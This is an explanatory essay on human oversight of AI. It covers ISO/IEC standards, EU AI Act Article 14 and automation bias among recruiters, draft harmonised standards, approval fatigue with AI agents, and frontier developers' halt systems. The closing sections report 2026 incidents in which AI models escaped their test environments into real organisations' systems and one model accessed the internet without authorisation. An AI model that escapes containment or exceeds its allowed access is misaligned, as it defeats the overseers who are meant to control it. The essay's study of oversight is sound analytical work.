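ISO and IEC have been writing ISO/IEC 42105, a document specifically about human oversight of AI systems, since August 2023. It reached a committee ballot in December 2024. On 24 November 2025, national standards bodies began a 12-week vote on the full draft (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). Germany's standards body lists only a draft dated November 2025 (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025), and ISO does not appear to have published the final version.

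The draft extends TS 8200 and gives guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" for every type of organisation and the whole life of a system. It could therefore connect the technical means of intervening with the people who are supposed to intervene. Its scope does not mention testing whether overseers catch errors. Because it is guidance, it would give auditors no new grounds for failing an employer, though they could use it to ask better questions. The European draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a separate document.

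ISO has registered a newer project to develop a standard on "human-machine teaming" for organisations that operate AI systems. This standard could be stricter because it would include requirements as well as guidance. The project is at an early stage, but its title already reflects the view of AI as a teammate.

### What a certificate proves about the hiring tool

Suppose the employer advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An applicant would first need to know whose management system it covers, and which parts of the business. If it covers only the employer's customer service department, it is irrelevant to hiring. If the provider holds the certificate, the auditor examined how the provider manages AI and may never have met the employer's recruiters.

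A certificate that covers the employer's hiring is reasonable evidence that the employer assessed the risks to applicants, assigned responsibilities, trained its staff and set up a procedure for correcting problems. It does not show that the tool ranks applicants accurately or that recruiters notice inaccurate rankings.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to monitor whether their controls are effective, meaning how far they carry out their planned activities and achieve their planned results. The employer writes the plan, so it decides what counts as effective. If it plans for two recruiters to review every ranking, a record of 10,000 reviews is enough to show that the control worked, even at under two minutes each. If it plans for recruiters to catch at least 80% of planted errors, it has to plant errors and count how many they catch. If they catch only half, the employer must review the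 control and update its plan, and an auditor can object if it ignores the result.

Either plan could lead to a certificate. Objectives must be measurable "if practicable", so an auditor has some grounds to press for the second plan. Annex B also mentions testing an AI system's performance by deliberately introducing errors, and the employer could easily extend such a test to its recruiters.

Even honest measurement can leave many applicants without a remedy. If the recruiters read the random sample of 5,000 applications described earlier but recognise only half of the good applicants in it, each month 195 of the 270 still miss out on an interview. The employer conforms if this is within the limit it set and a designated manager accepts the residual risk, and the applicants have no say in either decision.

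*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. An auditor can use documents and interviews to check whether recruiters overseeing an AI system are prepared and in a position to intervene, but can tell whether they reduce the risks only by examining their decisions.

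### The case for certifying processes, and the criticism

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum hit rate, and critics can fairly ask why. One reason is that no single figure would suit both a hiring tool and a cancer test, or both a small shop and a bank. Another is that test results go out of date. If the provider updates the tool in April, a test from March may no longer apply, whereas a certified employer must reassess its risks whenever a significant change occurs. Certification also gives the employer a deadline and an external auditor, which a voluntary framework does not. Many companies already have similar systems for security and quality, so they may do this work even if they would not have built a system from scratch.

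These are good reasons to have a management system, but there is little evidence yet that this one reduces harm. *LAAF* describes evidence on the standard's adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Raza and colleagues note that such frameworks typically do not prescribe common operational metrics, so a buyer cannot compare two hiring tools by their certificates.

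Companies can also overstate what a certificate covers. *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI* (Von Maltitz, 2026) announces the certification of 1Stream, a South African company that sells AI voice agents. In the statement, 1Stream's chief executive asks, "Can you trust the AI that's speaking to your customers?" and offers the certificate as independent verification. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, a certificate can warrant trust that a company manages AI methodically, but it does not cover the separate contract that the company's voice agent gives correct answers.

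The same objection applies to claims about oversight. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes judging human involvement by controllability, authority and contestability, and argues that organisations need evidence for their claims. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity. ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 8200 help an employer document controllability and authority. They are weaker on contestability, because applicants can report a problem without being able to challenge the decision.

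Outsiders also see little of what the auditor saw. The employer makes its list of controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and the standards are usually for sale, with ISO/IEC 42005 costing 181 Swiss francs. A customer or works council that wants to judge the hiring tool should therefore ask not only for the certificate but also for its scope, the statement of applicability, the limit on wrongly low-ranked applicants and the recruiters' latest hit rate. An employer that cannot supply the hit rate may still be certified, but it does not know whether its oversight works.

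## The EU AI Act and its draft standards

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but under the EU AI Act, employers that use AI to rank job applicants will have to assign competent people to oversee it. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the Act

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The others are robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

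Agency means that people can make informed decisions about an AI system and, where possible, challenge it. Oversight helps to protect that autonomy, whether people are in the loop, on the loop or in command. The Expert Group accepted that people often cannot intervene in every decision, but said that the less oversight they can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. By that rule, an employer whose two recruiters cannot read 10,000 applications a month should test its hiring tool more thoroughly.

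The guidelines also included questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether they had taken safeguards against over-reliance on AI used at work. The Act's wording on this point is weaker.

The guidelines had no legal force. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text of 2024 made human oversight mandatory, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of such a system. A provider can exempt a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a tool that scores applicants on their likely suitability almost certainly profiles them.

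### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, has five paragraphs.

1. **Design.** Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. **Aim.** Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
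3. **Measures.** Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. **Abilities.** The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it; to remain aware of automation bias; to interpret the output correctly; to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all; and to intervene or stop the system safely.
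5. **Biometrics.** If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The most important word in Article 14 is "effectively", because oversight is not effective if nobody has time to press the stop button. But the only number in the article is the two people required to confirm a biometric match. An employer cannot work out from the article how many recruiters are needed for 10,000 applications, or what share of bad rankings they should catch.

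### What falls on the provider and what on the employer

| Article | The hiring tool's provider | The employer |
|---|---|---|
| **9: Risk management** | Identifies and reduces risks, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable | – |
| **13: Information** | Supplies instructions covering accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | – |
| **14: Human oversight** | Builds oversight measures in or specifies them | Carries out the measures left to it |
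| **26: Deployers' duties** | – | Follows the instructions, assigns overseers, monitors the tool, keeps its logs and tells applicants about it |
| **27: Fundamental rights impact assessment** | – | Assesses the impact before first use, if it is a public body or provides public services |
| **86: Explanation** | – | Explains the tool's role in a decision to an applicant who asks |

Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before turning to other controls, information and training. If the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, the provider should therefore try to correct that before relying on recruiters to notice. The provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but it must consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the employer's staff to have,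 and the context in which they will probably use the tool.

Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define "support", which could include time. The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use of the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed.

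The instructions for use connect the two sets of duties. If the provider writes that a recruiter should spend at least three minutes on each application, the employer would need 500 recruiter hours a month. Running the tool with 300 would breach the instructions and therefore Article 26. The Act thus allows for a binding workload limit, but a provider is unlikely to set one because customers buy the tool to save recruiters' time. The employer could also point out that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources for oversight.

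Article 27 does not apply to most private employers. Among private companies, it mainly covers lenders and life and health insurers. A public hospital that used the same hiring tool would have to describe who could be harmed, how its staff would oversee the tool and what the hospital would do if something went wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets deployers covered by Article 27 reuse parts of the impact assessment they already carry out under data protection law.

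Article 86 gives a rejected applicant a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act. Neither right obliges the employer to reconsider the application, though an explanation such as "the tool ranked you 4,012th and a recruiter agreed" might help the applicant decide whether to sue for discrimination.

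### Automation bias as a legal term

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article defines automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Psychologists use the term both for a recruiter who follows a bad ranking and for one who overlooks a garbled transcript because no warning appeared, but the article's wording fits the first case better.

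The Act's history offers little explanation of why legislators chose to name automation bias. The European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and cited experiments, but the final recitals omit this. The Act names no other bias, not even algorithm aversion, which made professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignore much of the AI's advice. A warning about automation bias might have made them ignore even more.

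Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen this one-sided approach because they preferred occasional human mistakes to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. But a provider that wants to avoid fines may then design its tool to make recruiters doubt it, for instance by displaying prominent warnings beside every score. If recruiters then rejected good recommendations, the employer and the applicants would be worse off.

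### Awareness without time to read

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act's duties do not match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, personality, training, accountability, workload, task complexity, colleagues and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload, the training and the choice of recruiters. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, which is to enable awareness of it.

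A provider might read this as a duty to display a notice. Recruiters who know about automation bias could still have under two minutes to review each application. A lighter workload would help even recruiters who had never heard of the term, though it would not make them more aware of the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by interpretation. They argue that because oversight has to be effective, a provider must check that its measures work, not just supply written information. They also read the employer's duty to provide competence, training and support in light of Article 14, so that the employer must address the causes of automation bias that it controls. This reading is plausible, but an employer could object that legislators mentioned automation bias in Article 14 and not in the article that sets out the employer's duty.

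The criticism is slightly too harsh on the Act as a whole, because Article 9 requires providers to consider the expected context of use. Recruiters approving rankings without reading applications is also an easily foreseeable misuse. A provider that took Article 9 seriously would study how its customers' recruiters work, though it could not make an employer hire more of them.

### Proving that a recruiter deferred too much

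A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. An authority would first have to prove the breach, which is hard because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating automation bias itself as evidence that the measures failed, but this is also hard to prove. One bad decision is not enough, since the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Repeating the process as an experiment would take a lot of time and money. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely instead on psychologists who review the working conditions and the records, including when recruiters made their decisions.

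It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, a provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The employer invites 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might reasonably consider this fair, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer either. EU discrimination law applies regardless, and courts have so far relied more on context than on statistics. If the provider, the overseer and a court can all disagree about whether a shortlist was fair, an expert can hardly show that the overseer was wrong to accept it.

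Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and ideally on all biases that affect people who work with AI. Providers, and preferably deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. They say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require something so expensive. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

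This proposal would allow a standard to improve without an amendment to the Act, but the research often provides no clear guidance. Explanations, for example, have improved reliance in some experiments and worsened it in others, so two providers could follow the research and build opposite interfaces. Requiring providers to test the interface with recruiters would resolve more of these design questions than requiring them to read the literature.

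### What the draft standard on human oversight adds

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are drafting standards meant to make the Act's general terms specific. They first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, but then gave oversight its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. It sells the draft from €105.20. Only the table of contents is free, and it shows what the draft covers but not how strict the requirements are.

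Even so, the headings in DIN's table of contents are much more specific than Article 14. The examples below are one way to apply them to the hiring tool.

| Heading in the draft | Possible application to the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| **Reaction timeframe** | Recruiters must be able to act before a rejection goes out, or while the employer holds it for a week |
| **Overload and conflict** | The employer plans for a January with 15,000 applications, which would take 750 hours to review |
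| **Retrospective review measures** | Recruiters read a random 500 low-ranked applications each month |
| **Alert-triggered intervention measures** | The tool flags foreign qualifications, which it handles badly, and a recruiter reads those applications |
| **Continuous monitoring measures** | An analyst watches for groups of applicants whose scores suddenly fall |
| **Testing for automation bias** | Recruiters review old applications with known ranking errors |
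| **Disregard** | A recruiter decides without using the score |
| **Override** | A recruiter moves an applicant up the ranking |
| **Reverse** | A recruiter withdraws a rejection that has already gone out |
| **Safe state transition** | The tool stops, holds all unsent rejections and passes the applications to recruiters |

The draft groups oversight measures by when people act, whereas the Expert Group's labels describe where people stand relative to the loop. The draft's grouping should make gaps in oversight easier to find. An employer that claims to have a person on the loop could mean any of the three categories of measure in the table. Under the draft's headings, it would have to say which. If it relied only on checking a monthly sample, the headings would make it easier to see that nobody could stop a rejection before it was sent.

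Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and one covers "limitations on residual risk" where the deployer carries out the oversight. If that last heading means what it appears to, a provider could not leave a serious risk in its tool and assume that the employer's recruiters would deal with it. That would address part of the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

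The heading on testing goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. It is close to the gold standard that Laux and Ruschemeier thought standards bodies would avoid. But the subsection on automation bias takes up less than a page, compared with about two pages on remote biometric identification. Whether the testing matters will depend on who has to run it, on which people and how often. A provider that tests its own well-rested staff once before launch will learn little about automation bias among a customer's recruiters when they are busy.

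### The drafts on risk, logging and quality

Three other documents cover duties that affect oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, sets out how providers should identify, estimate, evaluate and control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft explicitly excludes risks to organisations, which makes it better suited to protecting applicants than ISO/IEC 42001.

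The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft, like NIST's framework, does not specify acceptable levels. Under the Act, unlike NIST's framework, the provider has to defend its limit to an authority that can order changes or impose fines.

Two definitions in the draft are relevant to automation bias. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can be unintentional and includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user. So if the instructions tell recruiters to read each application, a provider should still expect some to just approve the ranking, and treat this as a risk. The definition of "state of the art" is less helpful. It covers generally accepted good practice but not necessarily research still at an experimental stage. A provider could argue that recent and partly contradictory findings on how people rely on language models fall outside it, although Laux and Ruschemeier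 want them included.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 is Part 1 of the framework that also includes DIN's oversight draft, and it now covers only logging. Its contents include events that help deployers monitor a system, but the people who review outputs have their own heading only under remote biometric identification. Unless the general clauses also cover reviewers, a hiring tool could meet the standard without recording whether a recruiter opened a CV, and a psychologist looking for automation bias would have few records to examine.

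CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. It resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex compares the two, but it defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The October 2025 draft also includes an informative annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights. Providers don't have to follow this annex, so a provider of hiring tools could conform to the standard without consulting any job applicants.

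### Checklists, forced errors and experiments

A company will also need a way to show that its oversight complies. Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Even a recruiter with under two minutes per application could meet all three criteria. Adding items such as a maximum shift length would help, but the list has no natural end.

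In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers counted how many errors they found and checked whether they overrode the outputs they should have. Researchers could also compare several designs. Such experiments need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result for one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can claim afterwards that almost any arrangement was the best possible.

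Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 based on a pilot scheme with companies. It recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice them. The deployer would use it before launch and in staff training. For the hiring tool, this would be the test with planted errors, but the provider would supply the software, so employers would not each have to design their own test.

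AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real mistake. But recruiters may be more alert when they know they are being tested. An employer could avoid both problems by adding fictional applicants to the live queue, since nobody would lose a job if a recruiter missed a false output about one of them.

Planted errors measure how many errors recruiters miss. To test whether the ranking caused them to miss any, a tester also needs a comparison group that does not see the ranking. In a hypothetical test, separate groups of recruiters judge the same 100 good applicants, all of whom the tool has wrongly ranked low.

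| Time per application | Rejected by recruiters without the ranking | Rejected by recruiters who see the ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 minutes** | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| **1.8 minutes** | 20 | 50 | 30 |

With 1.8 minutes of reading time, recruiters who see the ranking reject 50 of the 100 good applicants. They would have rejected 20 without it, so the ranking accounts for the other 30. With three minutes, its effect is half as large. These results would show that both the design and the workload contribute to automation bias, and would give the provider a reason to put a minimum reading time in its instructions. A provider could run such a test once for many customers, which partly answers the objection about cost.

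Some of AESIA's other advice is demanding. It usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume, and considers review after the event less suitable because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. To follow this advice, the employer would need about four recruiters. AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which would fill the possible gap in the logging draft. It further recommends having a plan to keep the process running after someone switches the system off.

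The guide's treatment of responsibility is less convincing. When it discusses automation bias, it places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system, but elsewhere it refers more broadly to responsible people at the provider and the deployer. An employer that used only the first passage in its training could turn its recruiters into a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they have no time to catch.

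### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Its stated reasons were the late arrival of standards and of national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |
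| **2 August 2030** | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union also clarified an exemption for older systems, which may matter more to applicants than the delay. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private employer that buys such a tool in 2029 might have no duty under Article 26 to assign overseers. Providers update AI tools often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates authorities regard as significant. A provider could hold back an improvement, such as better treatment of career gaps, to keep the exemption.

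It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The regulation did not postpone it, so formally applicants have had a right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right depends on the tool being high-risk, and the rules for classifying tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The regulation also weakened an existing duty. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. An employer could probably comply by offering its recruiters a short course. However, the Commission must now cover deployers' duties under Article 26 in its future guidelines on high-risk systems, and could explain there what "necessary support" means for an overseer's workload.

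The standards are at different stages.

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **EN 18286** | Quality management | Approved and cited in the Official Journal |
| **prEN 18228** | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| **prEN 18229-1** | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| **prEN 18229-3** | Human oversight | Draft, with German comments closed on 7 October 2026 |

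The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers that meet the standard can therefore be presumed to comply with the Act on quality management. The presumption does not cover human oversight, which still has no harmonised standard. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, without an outside body, before selling the tool, so a vague standard on oversight would leave it plenty of room to judge its own compliance leniently.

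Public scrutiny of the drafts could help, but few people outside the committees can follow the work. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed. An organisation that represents job applicants, for example, has an interest in the clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias, but currently has to buy the draft to read them.

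### What already protects applicants

Until the Act's duties apply, job applicants can rely on discrimination law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered how heavily the final decision depended on the automated score. On that basis, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated even if a person, such as a recruiter who approves every rejection, had the formal power to change it, and even if the provider and deployer followed the AI Act's oversight rules.

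If recruiters accept nearly every ranking in under two minutes, a court might therefore treat the rejections as automated. The employer would then need one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the applicant's consent or necessity for a contract. Under either exception, the employer must also let the applicant contest the decision and have a person reconsider it, which is more than Article 86 of the AI Act offers.

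## Rules for AI agents and frontier models

The hiring tool gives recruiters one ranking to check for each applicant. Suppose the provider replaces it with an **AI agent**, which plans and carries out a task over many steps. For each application, the agent reads the CV, looks up the applicant's qualifications, scores them, updates the database, checks the interviewers' calendars, drafts a message, sends it and files a note. These eight actions per application add up to 80,000 a month. If the two recruiters had to approve every action in the 300 hours they have, they would have 13.5 seconds for each.

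### Why step-by-step approval breaks down

According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), agents act so fast that overseers may not notice an unauthorised action before it does harm. IMDA also warns that making people approve actions continuously leads to automation bias and alert fatigue. A recruiter with **approval fatigue** has seen so many requests that they approve new ones without reading them.

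Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps order too much or too little. Suppose each of the hiring agent's eight steps goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects itself. About 7.7% of applications, or 770 a month, would then contain at least one mistake. A recruiter who saw only the final message would have to work out which step went wrong.

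Only some of these mistakes are easy to undo. An agent can rebook an interview it scheduled at the wrong time, but it cannot unsend a rejection. Step-by-step approval puts the few irreversible actions in the same queue as thousands of harmless ones.

The largest agent systems take too many actions for a person to approve each one. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent took one action a minute, a person spending five seconds on each action would need almost 14 hours to review one minute's work.

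### Measuring whether people still review

IMDA recommends two measurements for auditing human approval. The override rate is how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Response time is how long they take to decide, and short times may point to fatigue or automation bias.

IMDA sets no threshold for the override rate or the response time. As with the ranking tool, the override rate means little unless the organisation also knows the error rate. Very short response times are more informative, since a run of two-second approvals shows that the recruiter has stopped reviewing.

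People can also stop reviewing an agent's actions because the software lets them. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without approval but by default asks before it edits them or runs a command. Approval for edits lasts for the session, while approval for a command can be permanent. Each standing approval lets later actions go ahead without review. To limit the danger, CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones before. An override rate based only on the requests people still receive would miss the actions that no longer need approval, so an organisation should also record what share of actions was sent to a person for approval.

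That share can be low by design. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent to handle the company's own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Example | Who checks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Password resets | The user confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
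| **30%** | Failed connections between systems | An engineer approves the fix before the agent applies it |
| **10%** | Security changes | Nobody, because the agent does not handle them |

These figures show how Dayos divided the work, not how well its engineers review it. The case study gives no error rates.

Raza and colleagues test the agent's part in human oversight. An agent that scores below 0.80 on one of their measures, confirmation-gating, can get no more than 1 out of 4 for oversight. If the score is the share of sensitive actions for which the agent waits for a person to confirm, 0.80 is a low threshold. A hiring agent that sends 9,000 rejections a month could meet it and still send 1,800 of them without asking.

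### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

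IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. An employer can therefore make an agent safer by removing tools it does not need, without adding approvals.

| | What IMDA recommends | For the hiring agent |
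|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | Only the tools and data the task needs, and no more authority than the person it acts for | It can read applications but not delete them or see staff salaries |
| **Approval** | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | A recruiter approves each rejection before it goes out |
| **Stopping** | A procedure for taking a faulty agent offline, and no action if the approval system fails | If no recruiter responds, the message stays unsent |
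| **Responsibility** | Separate duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users, with suppliers' duties set by contract | An executive sets the agent's limits, and the provider must report changes to the model |

Limits on permissions are the most dependable of these measures because they work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. IMDA prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over instructing the agent not to use it. In another case study, a human resources director caps the total bank transfer before a payroll agent starts work, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits.

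Approval points reduce the number of requests but not necessarily the work. If the recruiters approve only the final message to each applicant, they get 10,000 requests a month instead of 80,000. That leaves 1.8 minutes for each, the same as with the ranking tool. IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear. Short requests save time, but recruiters can't see from them what the agent overlooked in the CV.

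In a case study on recruitment, the software company X0PA requires human approval for shortlisting and final selection, shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking, and trains them to expect mistakes about unusual career paths. These measures are sensible and address the hiring tool's problem with career gaps. But the case study does not report how many mistakes recruiters catch or how long they have to review each applicant.

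IMDA also recommends testing controls before deployment. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it suggests attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions block them, and checking that human approval works. An employer could also test the agent's off switch by stopping it halfway through a batch.

IMDA's guidance is weakest on naming who is responsible. It wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". If one agent answers for another, the chain may not end with a person who can explain what happened. A department can also be hard to question, because responsibility is spread across many people. The employer should name a responsible person for every agent.

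### The Berkeley profile and NIST's work

A second framework comes from the University of California, Berkeley. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page risk-management profile that Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published in February 2026. They argue that model-centred approaches cannot deal adequately with agents, which can make decisions independently and pursue sub-goals. For example, two employers might use the same model in agents with different permissions, one only to read applications and the other to send rejections. Testing the model alone would give both employers the same result, though only the second agent can reject someone by itself. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* presents the profile as a guide to assessing, managing and reducing such risks, but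 a university centre cannot require companies to use it.

NIST's own work on agents has concentrated on security. In March 2026 the think tank FDD submitted a comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Security matters because an attacker who hijacks an agent gains its permissions, but even a perfectly secure agent can exhaust the person approving its actions. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, attributes the proposal for an agentic profile of the NIST framework to community efforts, not to NIST. Dhiman also sees a widening gap between agents and all three main instruments: NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Organisations can still apply NIST's four functions to an agent, but they have to work out the approval points and permissions themselves.

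### What frontier developers promise

**Frontier models** are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many agents run on them. Their developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that these frameworks share. They include conditions for halting development, as well as internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its policy.

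OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In Bovens's terms, the leadership is the actor and the committee is the forum. This provides internal accountability, but the actor and the forum belong to the same organisation, and the people who assess the risk cannot veto a release.

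Regulation adds some outside pressure. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the responsible legal entity for the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California. Regulators therefore know which company to question. Outside experts also test safeguards and advise the internal safety groups.

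### OpenAI's halt system and safety reviews

In 2026, models from several developers escaped their test environments and entered real organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites one such incident and signs that the company's next model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as reasons for stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own, which made that argument look weaker.

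OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system checks whether a job still has permission each time it requests more output from the model, so the stop works even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include an off switch. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the model stops because it gets no permission, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains. Control Room covers all frontier research jobs, while customer services have a separate shutdown procedure.

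This is a much stronger power to halt than a policy that allows someone to stop a model. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system triggers the stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that in an incident on 20 September, monitoring detected a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after about two and a half hours. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little of it.

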